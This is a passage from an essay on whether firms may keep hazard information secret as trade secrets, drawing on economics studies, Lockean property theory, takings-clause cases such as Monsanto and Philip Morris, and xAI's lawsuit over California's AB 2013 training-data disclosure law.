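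In his 1989 article *Justifying Intellectual Property*, the philosopher Edwin Hettinger raised a more general difficulty with the incentive argument. He found it somewhat paradoxical to restrict the use of ideas now so that people will have more ideas to use later. The restriction can be worthwhile, but its defenders have to show that the later gain exceeds the present loss and that no better method is available. For example, governments could pay for research directly and let everyone use the results.

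Trade secrets are harder to justify under this test than patents are, for a reason Justice William Douglas gave in his dissent in *Kewanee*. Harshaw could probably have had a seventeen-year patent in return for full disclosure. Instead it got a permanent injunction against its former employees and disclosed nothing.

When a firm hides information about a hazard, the present loss that Hettinger describes can include physical harm. People who don't know the path of a toxic cloud may walk into it, whereas if a firm hides a better way to grow crystals, other people make worse crystals for a while.

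### What the studies found

Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) point out in *Trade secrets and innovation* that industrial managers, when surveyed, usually rate secrecy and a head start on competitors well above patents as ways to profit from new products and processes. That is good evidence that secrecy is profitable for the firms that use it. It is harder to find out whether secrecy increases innovation overall, because researchers cannot count inventions that firms have hidden.

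The best natural experiment comes from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which American states adopted at different times from 1981 onwards. The economist Ivan Png scored each state's law from 0 to 1 on six features, such as whether merely acquiring a secret counts as misappropriation and how large punitive damages can be. Virginia's score rose, for instance, because the state dropped a requirement that the owner use the information and raised the limit on punitive damages from half to twice the actual damages. Png then compared firms before and after such changes in state law.

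*Law and Innovation* (Png 2017) covered American businesses from 1979 to 1998. Under the new law, the average drug company spent 3.2 per cent more on research and development, and the average maker of computers and office equipment 3.1 per cent more. Spending did not change significantly among makers of soaps and cleaners or makers of industrial machinery. The increase was concentrated in larger companies and high-technology industries.

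A companion study, *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), found a much bigger effect on what firms published. Png reasoned that stronger trade secret law should reduce patenting by making secrecy more attractive for any given technology, but also increase it by making more products worth selling, some of which will contain patented parts. States might have changed their laws because of trends in patenting, so Png used the timing of three unrelated uniform laws to help isolate the effect. The new law was associated with 38.6 per cent fewer patents after one year and smaller reductions later.

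In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, Ganglmair and Reimers (2019) studied about 1.45 million patents whose American inventors and owners were all in a single state. They found that stronger trade secret protection reduced patents on processes by more than patents on products, as one would expect, since a competitor can buy and examine a product but usually can't walk into the factory. In their simulations, the lost disclosure can seriously slow later inventions, but a large enough increase in first inventions could make up for it, especially in industries where inventors seldom build on each other's work.

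Contigiani and colleagues studied a much harsher rule, the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets a court stop an employee from taking a job with a competitor if the employee could not do it without drawing on the old employer's secrets. In 1995 an appeals court upheld an order that kept William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, from starting a new job at Quaker for several months, although he had no non-compete agreement. The researchers followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003 and compared those in states that adopted the doctrine with those elsewhere. They counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those cited more often by later patents. After a state adopted the doctrine, this measure fell by 4 to 6 per cent. In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case took place, it fell by about 7 per cent relative to other Midwestern states.

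Some of that drop probably came from firms keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, but the researchers found that this did not explain all of it. Their results better fit the idea that inventors have less reason to do impressive work when they cannot use it to get a job elsewhere.

Taken together, these results give the incentive argument modest support. Legal protection seems to raise research spending a little in some industries, but firms then publish less, and a rule that traps employees may reduce innovation. (A solvent maker is a chemical company, but whether it would behave more like the drug makers or the soap makers is anyone's guess.)

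The studies also provide little evidence about hazard information. Every law the researchers examined changed what a firm could do to a competitor or a departing employee, and none required a firm to tell its neighbours about a danger. A company that publishes the likely path of a gas cloud can still sue anyone who steals its recipe, so most of the incentive Png measured would remain.

### Why hazard secrets are worth money

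Keeping a danger secret can save a firm money for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose the solvent company's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a release became public. The figure would not help a competitor make the same solvent. The company might still lose money if residents sued, a regulator ordered a second relief valve, or customers switched to a supplier that seemed less likely to shut down suddenly.

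The incentive argument holds that firms should profit from secrecy because the profit pays for research that benefits other people. It doesn't justify protecting the profit a firm makes by hiding a hazard to avoid a lawsuit or a safety order. That money comes largely from the people who bear the risk, and it has no particular connection with research. The firm also gains more from secrecy when the hazard is greater.

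Keeping a hazard secret can steer research in the wrong direction. Imagine that a company can develop either of two processes. The first is $10 million a year cheaper to run but exposes the town to $50 million a year in expected harm, and the second is safe. If the company can hide the hazard, it will choose the first. If it has to disclose the hazard, residents and regulators may make the first process more expensive than the second, which gives the company a reason to spend its research budget on safety. Lyndon suggests adding to that incentive with environmental patents, which would reward research into less polluting technologies.

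Some hazard information does have value to competitors, though. Lemley notes that trade secret law protects "negative know-how", or knowledge of what doesn't work. Suppose the solvent company spent $3 million discovering that its mixture becomes unstable above a certain temperature. A competitor who read the results would save that money, and the company might regret having paid for the tests. The usual incentive argument therefore applies here. But sharing the results would also make the competitor's neighbours safer, so this is a better argument for paying the company for its tests than for keeping the results secret and risking an accident in another town.

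Lyndon accepts that the innovation argument is the strongest general case for protecting trade secrets, but thinks it may be overstated. Secrecy is more useful in some industries than in others, and firms have other ways to profit from research. She concludes that the economic reasons for trade secrets do not support a right to withhold information about people's exposure to chemicals. If legislators refused to treat pollution and health data as trade secrets, firms would rely more on the alternatives. One alternative she proposes is a specialised patent or registration system for chemicals.

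Lyndon also observes that officials who must decide whether to release a secret are outsiders, so they can't fully appreciate what it is worth or measure the risk of releasing it. She calls the result a "Pandora's Box" effect, because keeping the secret always looks safer. A company can take advantage of this by claiming that every document in its files reveals how to make its product. An official can respond by asking how a competitor would use each document to make the product.

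### A worked example

A numerical example helps show how much depends on warning residents without revealing the process. Suppose a plant is larger and more dangerous than the solvent company's, and keeping its process secret is worth $20 million a year to its owner. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a release that would do $5 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. If residents knew what to do, a release would do half as much damage, reducing the expected harm by $25 million a year.

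Publishing only the warning would cost the company $2 million a year, including the leaflets, the drills and losses from the little that rivals could infer from them. Publishing the whole process would cost it the full $20 million without protecting residents any better.

| | Yearly cost to the company | Yearly fall in expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Publish the warning | $2 million | $25 million | $23 million |
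| Publish the whole process | $20 million | $25 million | $5 million |

Publishing the recipe would cost another $18 million and save nobody, so the incentive argument is a good reason to keep the recipe secret, but it is a very poor reason to withhold the warning. The table favors the company in one respect, because it counts every dollar the company loses as a loss to society. If competitors copied the process, they would probably cut prices, and the solvent's buyers would gain some of what the company lost.

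The company would still prefer to say nothing, because it would pay the $2 million while the residents would receive the $25 million benefit. The threat of lawsuits would not change this if the company were worth $400 million. A release would bankrupt it whether the damage came to $5 billion or, with a warning, $2.5 billion, so the warning would save it nothing, even if the courts awarded every victim full compensation. The company would have to be worth at least $2.7 billion for the reduction in its expected damages to cover the $2 million cost.

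The solvent company's reactor has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a release that would do $2 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. A warning that halved that harm would save $1 million a year, so it would be worth giving only if it cost less than that, as a leaflet and an annual siren test probably would. Different assumptions could reverse the result. With the same damage, the warning stops being worthwhile when the yearly chance of a release falls below about one in 1,250, because there is less expected harm to prevent.

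The warning might also be less effective. At the larger plant, publishing it is worthwhile if it reduces the harm by more than 4 per cent, but publishing the whole process is worthwhile only above 40 per cent. The higher threshold applies when the warning reveals the process, as when the name of a gas gives away the chemistry. In that case, a modest improvement in safety would not justify disclosure. The fracking industry offers some evidence of how readily competitors copy what firms disclose.

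Publication could also make a release more likely, for example by helping a saboteur. With the warning in place, the yearly chance of a release would have to rise from 1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent to cancel the $23 million gain. Publishing an evacuation map is unlikely to raise it that much, but publishing a diagram of the control system might.

Finally, the $20 million may understate the value of secrecy. Publishing the whole process could do great harm if firms abandoned research worth far more than that to the public because they feared losing their recipes. That would strengthen the case for protecting recipes, but it would do little to justify withholding warnings that don't reveal them.

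These calculations compare total benefits and harms, and leave aside whether residents have a right to be warned. The incentive argument also rests on total benefits and harms, so if these favour the warning, a defender of silence needs a different argument.

### Would firms stop testing?

The most serious reply is that the example assumes somebody already knows about the danger. Firms that must disclose dangers may stop looking for them. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell explained how this could happen in their 2012 article, *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

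In one model, a firm can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. Suppose a test costs $1 million and is equally likely to come out well or badly. A good result would raise the firm's profits by $4 million if customers heard about it, and a bad one would lower them by the same amount. If the firm may keep a bad result secret, the test brings in $2 million on average, which is more than it costs. If the firm must publish either result, the gains and losses cancel out on average, so it has no financial reason to test. Customers will be somewhat suspicious of a firm that says nothing, but they can't assume the worst, because it may never have tested.

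Polinsky and Shavell agree that once a firm has the information, customers are better off if it must share it. But they show that a duty to disclose may leave less information to share, and that people could be worse off as a result. The same holds if firms are liable only for negligence. If firms must pay for all the harm they cause, careless or not, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent. Not all the economic theory favours silence. In an earlier model, published in 1994, Shavell found that sellers who are free to keep quiet tend to spend too much on acquiring information, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose.

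The reply is weaker when the danger falls on outsiders. In the 2012 model, firms test in the hope of good results, because customers will pay more for a safer product. The plant's neighbours aren't paying for anything, so a company that is free to keep quiet has little to gain from showing them that its reactor is safe. It may still test the reactor to avoid losing it and its staff.

A duty to disclose could still discourage those tests, since a bad result might bring lawsuits or an expensive order from a regulator. The town would then lose the repairs that companies make after testing, but not the results, which it never received under secrecy.

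Suppose there are many plants like the one in the example, all of them now test, and the resulting repairs are worth $10 million a year at each. The $50 million of expected harm remains after those repairs. A duty to publish warnings adds $23 million at each plant that keeps testing and loses $10 million at each plant that stops. The duty does more harm than good only if more than about seven in ten plants stop testing. If the repairs are worth $100 million, that threshold falls to just under two in ten. The objection is therefore strongest where firms can fix most of what they find, and weakest where a danger remains after the repairs.

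Liability for all harm doesn't solve the problem at this plant, despite its effect in the model, because the model assumes that firms can pay and this one can't. Shavell himself had analysed such cases in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

### Making firms test and making rivals pay

If a company responds to a duty to disclose hazards by not testing for them, a legislature can require it to test. The company then has to pay for the test whatever the result, and can no longer skip it to avoid disclosure.

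A duty to test is harder to write than a duty to disclose because regulators have to know which tests to ask for, and a company that fears the result can choose a method that is unlikely to find anything. The law can also make tests too hard to order. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to a lot of it, before it could require tests. The agency often couldn't show this without the data those tests would have provided. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests. The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, instead requires companies to supply safety data before they can sell most chemicals in quantity.

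Legislators could apply the same idea to the plant by treating an untested reactor as a dangerous one. The company would have to pay for sirens, drills and a second relief valve until it produced evidence that the town didn't need them. A good test result would then save the company money. This would restore its reason to test, since firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model test in the hope of good results.

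Compulsory testing makes copying a more serious concern, because once the government publishes one company's studies, a second company can rely on them. Each company then has a reason to wait for another to test first. Secrecy would prevent this, but it would also hide the results from doctors and the public. Secrecy can also lead companies to repeat one another's experiments, and Lyndon cites a report that rivalry between firms had led to testing on more animals.

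American pesticide law deals with the problem by making the second company pay. Under rules that Congress adopted in 1978, a company that registers a new active ingredient gets ten years in which no competitor may rely on its studies without permission. For fifteen years after the company submits a study, competitors who rely on it must offer compensation wherever the exclusive period does not apply, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two sides cannot agree. Meanwhile, members of the public can ask to see the health and safety data, while manufacturing processes generally remain confidential. (Monsanto attacked the scheme as a taking of its property, with partial success.)

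Releasing a pesticide's safety studies but making competitors pay to rely on them is a good answer to the incentive argument, because it protects the company's investment without keeping the danger secret. A competitor needs the government's approval to sell a pesticide, and the government can refuse until the competitor has offered to pay. Foreign competitors are harder to charge, since they might use the released studies to get approval in their own countries. Congress tried to prevent this by barring the release of the data to multinational pesticide makers and their agents. Arbitrators who set the payment also face a difficult choice between charging a competitor a share of what the studies cost and charging it a share of what it gained by entering the market sooner.

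The scheme would help the solvent company less. No competitor needs the company's estimate of its own reactor's reliability to get a permit, so none would pay for it. But competitors wouldn't benefit from seeing it for free either, because the condition of one plant's relief valves is of no use to a company with a different plant. The tests that showed when the mixture becomes unstable are more like a pesticide study, and a regulator could let competitors use them for a fee when they apply to build similar reactors.

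Compensation also rewards favorable studies more than unfavorable ones. If a study shows that a pesticide is fairly safe, competitors will want to sell the same chemical and will pay to rely on the study. If it shows that the chemical causes cancer, few will want to sell it, and the company that paid for the study may recover nothing. Companies are therefore least likely to be paid for the studies that people most need to see, so a legislature that relies on compensation still has to require the tests.

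## Can a firm own information about a danger it creates?

A homeowner can usually refuse to let strangers camp in her garden because it is hers, without showing that society gains from the refusal. If firms own their secrets in the same way, nobody has to prove that secrecy increases research spending or that its benefits exceed its costs. The solvent company could say that the test results in its cabinet belong to it because it paid its engineers to run the tests.

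### Labour and desert

John Locke gave the classic argument for ownership in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wanted to explain how one person could come to own land or fruit that God had given to everybody in common. Adapted to trade secrets, the argument goes like this:

- People own themselves, so they own their labour.
- When someone works on a thing that nobody owns, the labour becomes part of it.
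- Anybody who took the thing would also take the labour.
- The worker therefore owns the thing, as long as others still have "enough, and as good".
- An inventor works on ideas that are open to everybody, and leaves other people just as free to work on them.
- The inventor therefore owns the invention, and a company that employs inventors buys it from them.

The Lockean proviso, the condition that an owner leave enough for others, is easier to meet with ideas than with land. A farmer who fences off a field leaves less land for other farmers, but a company that works out a new way to make solvent takes no ideas away from its rivals. Trade secrets also meet the condition more easily than patents do, because a patent binds a rival who makes the same invention independently and a trade secret doesn't. Robert Nozick objected to this effect of patents in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), since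 the rival might have made the invention even if the patent holder had never existed.

Nozick also questioned why mixing my labour with a thing should make it mine. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, it isn't clear why I should gain the sea rather than lose the juice. Some defenders of property therefore rely on desert instead, arguing that people who work hard to make something useful deserve a reward and those who copy them without doing the work do not. Harshaw Chemical is a sympathetic example. It took seventeen years to learn to grow a 17-inch crystal, and it would seem unfair if former employees could take the method with them.

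### Hettinger's objections

Edwin Hettinger's 1989 article remains one of the best-known criticisms of both versions. He accepted that labour gives people some claim to what they make, but doubted that labour gives them the right to stop everyone else from using it. He also questioned the incentive argument.

One reason to doubt that a firm can own information is that people can share information without losing it. If a competitor learns a firm's method of growing crystals, the firm can still use it. The firm will answer that it loses its lead over competitors. Hettinger replied that a right to keep using what you made is different from a right to whatever the market will pay for it. The market price is high only because other people can't use the information, so the price can't justify keeping them out.

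This objection proves less than it may seem to. If a stranger copied my diary, I would have a good complaint even though I still had every word of it. Likewise, people aren't all entitled to information just because its owner can share it and still have it. But this does remove the simplest argument for excluding them, which is that one person's use leaves less for others, as when someone eats an apple.

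Hettinger also argued that the value of an invention is a joint social product, because inventors build on earlier discoveries. He compared someone who adds the final improvement to the last person needed to lift a car, who should not get full credit for lifting it. The solvent company relied on generations of published chemistry. Its estimate of the danger depends even more on other people, since learning what a gas does to human lungs requires records of people or animals that breathed it. The estimate matters to outsiders only because they live where the cloud would go.

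He objected to the desert argument because labour may deserve a reward other than exclusive control. A society could give inventors fees, prizes, salaries or public recognition. Market value is also a poor measure of what they deserve, because a lucky guess may be worth more than a decade of careful work. The engineers who found the weakness in the reactor deserve thanks, and the company may deserve payment for tests that help other plants, as under the data compensation rules for pesticides. But it would be strange to reward a company for discovering that it endangers its neighbours by letting it hide the danger from them.

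Hettinger's objections are compatible with a limited right. If Harshaw's employees promise to keep a method secret and then take it to a competitor, Harshaw can reasonably object without claiming that it invented crystal growing alone or deserves to control the method forever. His arguments count much more strongly against the idea that a company may do as it likes with any fact its staff have worked to learn.

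### Trade secrets as a right of use

The company still has to answer Bone's question of why a stranger who has made no promise and committed no trespass has a duty to respect a trade secret. Claeys (2011), in *Private Law Theory and Corrective Justice in Trade Secrecy*, looks for the source of that duty in property. He argues that tort, contract, equity and unjust enrichment can't supply it because they all correct wrongs, and some other body of norms has to establish what counts as a wrong. The freedom to compete, or to form confidential relationships, could in principle do this, but Claeys thinks neither fits enough of the law.

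He concludes that an interest in a trade secret makes most sense as a "usufructuary property interest", or as something that existing legal categories don't adequately cover. A usufruct is a right to use and benefit from something without owning it. Rights in running water are the usual example. A mill owner beside a river may use the current but does not own the river, and people downstream have rights in the same water.

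This account explains why a rival who discovers the same process may use it, just as another mill may use the same river. It also gives a reason to condemn the photographers who flew over DuPont's unfinished plant, since they interfered with DuPont's use of its process before the company could start production. But a mill owner's right to use the river has never included a right to poison the people who drink from it. If trade secrets are like water rights, a firm's control over its information is already limited by its neighbours' rights.

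### Does the duty not to harm extend to silence?

Even full ownership does not include a right to use property to harm others. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré included a prohibition on harmful use among the standard features of ownership he listed in a 1961 essay. Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, also accepted this limit, writing that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, "but not in your chest."

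The company could accept all this and still argue that keeping information about its reactor secret doesn't itself injure anyone. If the reactor injures people, they can sue over the reactor.

Two English cases about spring guns, which landowners rigged to fire at trespassers, suggest why this reply fails. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns, and one of them shot him. He could not recover damages from the owner. In *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), a youth climbed a wall to fetch a neighbour's escaped peafowl and set off a gun that the owner had hidden to protect his tulips. The owner gave no notice because he wanted to catch a thief, and the court held him liable. The guns were equally dangerous and both victims were trespassing, but only the first victim knew about the danger.

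Operating something dangerous without a warning is therefore a different act from operating it with one, and it can be wrong when the other is not. The same applies to the larger chemical plant in the earlier calculation. A warning would have reduced the expected harm by $25 million a year, so the company's silence makes its reactor more dangerous to the town. The residents have a stronger complaint than the youth did, because they are in their own homes. Holbrook was not excused by the value of his tulips or by the fact that a notice would have made the thief harder to catch, and a company likewise can't excuse its silence just by showing that silence is profitable.

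This limit on ownership applies only to dangers that the owner creates or controls. A mining company's geologist might find that a hillside could collapse on a village. Like the hiker who saw the corroded valve, the company would have a reason to warn people, but the rule against harmful use would apply to it only if it started to dig.

### Does secrecy leave the neighbours worse off?

Whether the company's silence violates Locke's proviso depends on what we compare the residents' situation with. If the company had never built the plant, the residents would not be living in the path of a possible gas cloud, so they are worse off. A defender of ownership will say that this is the wrong comparison, because the danger comes from the reactor and the company claims to own only the test results. If nobody had run the tests, the residents would know no more than they do now, so the company's ownership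 of the results takes nothing from them.

Nozick used similar reasoning about a medical researcher who creates a treatment for a disease and sells it only on his own terms. He argued that the researcher doesn't make patients worse off, because without him they would have had no treatment. We would judge the researcher very differently if he had also been spreading the disease. Unlike Nozick's researcher, the solvent company is creating the danger, and it is doing so through the same business it claims to own.

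In any case, the defender's argument supports only the company's claim that it may stay silent. Suppose a resident photographs the corroded valves from an aeroplane, and the company asks a court to stop her from showing the pictures to anyone. Enforcing the company's property right would keep her neighbours from learning about the danger, so it would leave them worse off than if the company had no such right, which is the comparison the defender preferred. The company also can't say that she is taking its work, because its tests did nothing to produce her photographs.

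Nozick recognised another way ownership can violate the proviso. If every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought isn't his fault. A firm that is the only source of information about a danger is in a similar position, though it usually caused the danger itself. But as long as the residents can protect themselves without the firm's recipe, the proviso gives no reason to make the firm share it.

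### When secrets count as constitutional property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. If a trade secret is property, a law that forces a firm to publish it may be a taking, and the government would then have to compensate the firm or give up the law.

The Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property in this sense in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, and it had to submit the studies to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell the products. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish such studies and use them to judge rivals' applications. Justice Harry Blackmun cited Locke's chapter on property for the view that people can own the products of their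 "labour and invention" as well as land and goods.

Blackmun then asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable investment-backed expectation that the agency would keep its studies secret, meaning that the company had spent its money relying on secrecy and that this reliance was reasonable. The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted each study.

| When Monsanto submitted the study | What federal pesticide law then provided | Would publishing its trade secrets be a taking? |
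|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not publish what the company had marked as a trade secret, if it qualified | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could publish safety data | No |

The Court did not block the law even for the middle period, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. For studies submitted later, Monsanto knew the terms and could choose whether to seek permission to sell its pesticides under them.

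In a footnote, Blackmun explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. If publication shows that a pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company loses money because people now think less of the product. That loss, he wrote, "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret." On this reasoning, the solvent company could not demand compensation for lawsuits or lost customers after the town learned about the reactor. It could ask only for the value of whatever its competitors learned from the warning, which would usually be very little.

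Patent owners may have less protection than trade secret owners. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that patent owners can't bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, and that the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" in 2018. Oddly, an inventor who tells the public how an invention works may have a weaker claim against the government than one who keeps it secret.

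### Tobacco ingredients

Musser knows of only one case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). In that case the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a 1996 Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's additives in order of weight and allowed the state to publish the lists if publication could reduce risks to public health.

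The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other would have limited that rule to land and applied the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld New York's refusal to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. Under that test, a court weighs how much the owner loses, what the owner reasonably expected, and the character of the government's action.

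He thought that the tobacco companies' losses could be enormous, because the lists would make their brands much easier to copy. A state that wanted to destroy such valuable secrets, he wrote, "should be required to show more than a possible beneficial effect". The AI company xAI later quoted this in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), part of its own lawsuit over a disclosure law.

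The ruling is a serious obstacle to laws that make whole recipes public in case somebody finds something harmful in them, but it is a weaker precedent for concealing a known danger. The Massachusetts law let the state publish a list of additives without first showing that any of them was harmful in the amounts smokers inhaled. The solvent company's file, by contrast, already contains an estimate of how likely the reactor is to release toxic gas and where the gas would go.

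### Epstein's defence of strong protection

Richard Epstein, a law professor and longtime advocate of stronger constitutional property rights, argued in a 2004 article on trade secrets and the Takings Clause that *Monsanto* gave trade secrets too little protection. If a firm's rights depend on what it expects, and its expectations depend on what the law says, a legislature can abolish the rights by announcing that it will no longer respect them. Monsanto's later studies lost their protection this way.

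Monsanto was free not to apply for permission to sell pesticides, but that isn't much of an answer. If a city announced that anyone who wanted a building permit next year had to give it a spare room, owners would have plenty of notice and could decide not to build. Most of us would still think the city was taking their rooms, because it was using its power over permits to get something else for free.

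Epstein's position also rests on an attractive principle. If everyone benefits from a firm's secret, everyone should pay for it through taxes, so that the firm's owners don't bear the whole cost. Having to pay also gives legislators a reason to ask whether they need the secret.

The Supreme Court has partly accepted this worry. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that farmers who chose to sell raisins had accepted a duty to hand over part of their crop. The Court rejected this argument and distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins are not dangerous pesticides but "a healthy snack." A state can attach more conditions to selling a dangerous product than to selling a harmless one.

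Epstein leaves room for such conditions. In *Takings* (1985), he argued that the government need not compensate people when it stops them from harming others through force, fraud or nuisance. A factory owner has no right to send poison over the neighbours' land, so the state takes nothing from the owner by preventing it. The same reasoning should cover a duty to warn people about poison that might escape. Epstein's theory would still give the solvent company strong grounds to object if a state published its recipe to benefit competitors, or demanded files that had little to do with any danger. These limits are reasonable, and a state can respect them and still publish the evacuation map.

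### Oregon's drug prices and xAI's training data

Courts have recently had to apply these principles to drug pricing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies challenged an Oregon law that makes them report their prices, costs and profits. The state may publish their trade secrets only if the public interest requires it, and according to inversecondemnation, a property law blog, it has never done so. A district court held that publication under this exception would be a taking, and the Ninth Circuit reversed.

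The companies had asked the court to reject the law before Oregon published anything. *What you don't know can hurt you*, a newsletter post about the ruling, explains that this made the claim very difficult to win. The judges could not conclude that every possible publication would upset a reasonable expectation or cause economic harm, or that the public interest could never outweigh the companies' interest in secrecy. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, reads the ruling more broadly, as barring drugmakers from ever bringing takings claims over their trade secrets. In June 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI had already filed its own brief, which is listed in the Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research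 and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026).

xAI has a direct interest in the answer. A California law known as AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to the public, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train them. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and whether the company cleaned it. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short summary that it said gave away no secrets, but it feared that California would want more.

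xAI argued that a competitor who knew its sources could improve its own models or imitate xAI's. It said that it had begun investing in its data in early 2023, almost a year before anyone introduced the bill in the legislature, and had expected federal and California trade secret law to protect it. It also complained that AB 2013 applies to models released as far back as January 2022.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that details about datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were significantly larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg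 Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

The ruling therefore doesn't establish that California may publish an AI company's secrets without paying. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) emphasise in *Trade Secrets 2026* that the judge ruled at an early stage and only on the complaint as xAI had written it. He also did not think xAI was likely to win on its other arguments, that the law was too vague and violated its freedom of speech.

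xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The district court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeals judges are deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, so their decision may not settle the question about property.

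AB 2013 also differs from a law about hazards because, as xAI complained, it doesn't require developers to warn the public about any dangers of their products. xAI contrasted it with narrower laws under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs to know a trade secret. That criticism of a broad disclosure law is sensible, but it would be much less useful to a company withholding evidence of a specific danger.

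Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that xAI had weak grounds for expecting secrecy. California already makes companies disclose chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and there was no tradition of exempting summaries of AI training data, because the industry was so new. The statutes xAI says it relied on are also poor evidence for its expectation. They protect secrets against misappropriation, and since *Corn Products* in 1919 companies have had good reason to know that legislators may still require disclosure.

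### Can a firm reasonably expect to keep quiet?

Laws passed now may later give AI companies better evidence that they expected to keep information secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines bills in four states that would require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks but let them redact trade secrets. If a state enacts such an exemption and decides ten years later that the public needs some of the redacted information, developers who spent billions of dollars in the meantime could argue that they had invested on the basis that the state had always let them keep it secret.

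Hattingh would therefore write a public-interest exception into the laws from the start. Developers could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how developers manage them. They could still redact it for other reasons, such as national security. California and Pennsylvania have similar rules in other areas of law. A California statute exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania can require storage tank owners to disclose public health and safety information even if it is secret.

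It is uncertain how much the exemptions would help the developers. In *Monsanto*, the government had explicitly promised to keep the company's data secret, while an exemption only allows a firm not to publish something. But in *Philip Morris*, as Hattingh points out, the court found a reasonable expectation without any explicit promise, because American law had traditionally allowed tobacco companies to keep their ingredients secret. Another court might reason the same way, and legislators could easily guard against this by adding a sentence to the statute saying that the exemption creates no lasting right.

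The moral question is harder to settle by drafting, because "expect" can mean to predict something or to claim it as a right. A factory owner who has dumped dye in a river for twenty years may predict that nobody will stop him, but it doesn't follow that he is entitled to continue, or that people downstream wrong him when they object. A long history of silence about tobacco or chemicals is likewise good evidence for predicting more silence. To show that a firm is entitled to silence, we need a reason why the people at risk should have to put up with it.

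A promise might be such a reason. If the state persuades a company to hand over a secret by promising to protect it, and then publishes it, the company has a fair complaint against the state. The state can meet that complaint by paying the company what the lost advantage over its competitors was worth. But the promise doesn't require the neighbours to remain ignorant, because they never made it, and officials who agreed to conceal a danger from them were giving away something that belonged to the neighbours.

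Under Blackmun's footnote, the state would compensate the firm only for what competitors gained. This answers neighbours who may object that, as taxpayers, they would be paying to learn about a danger to themselves. At the larger plant, where keeping the process secret was worth $20 million a year, the state might owe a great deal for publishing the process, but it would owe little or nothing for publishing the evacuation map.

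Firms can fairly ask for stable rules. A company that built its plant under one law may need time to rewrite manuals or retrain staff when the law changes, and a legislature that gives it no time treats it badly. That is a reason to set the deadline some months away, but it doesn't entitle the company to go on concealing a serious danger because it budgeted for doing so, any more than a landlord could insist on keeping faulty wiring because he had budgeted for it.

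An expectation of being allowed to stay silent is especially hard to defend if the firm had reason to think its activity was dangerous when it invested. Hattingh notes that most leading AI developers published plans for managing catastrophic risks before any state required them to. They could reasonably have expected legislators to ask what they had left out.

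## Would disclosure let others profit unjustly from the firm's work?

A company that can't show that it owns its test results may still object when someone else makes money from them. Suppose a rival gets hold of the solvent company's files and learns the temperature above which the mixture becomes unstable. It saves the $3 million that the company spent finding out, and it can sell its own solvent for less. Even someone who doubts that anybody can own a temperature may think that the rival should not keep the whole saving. The argument from unjust enrichment goes like this:

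- The company paid for work that produced useful information.
- The rival uses the information without having paid for any of the work.
- The rival gains, and the company loses sales to it.
- Nobody is entitled to keep a gain made in this way at another's expense.
- Courts should therefore stop the rival from using the information, or make it pay.

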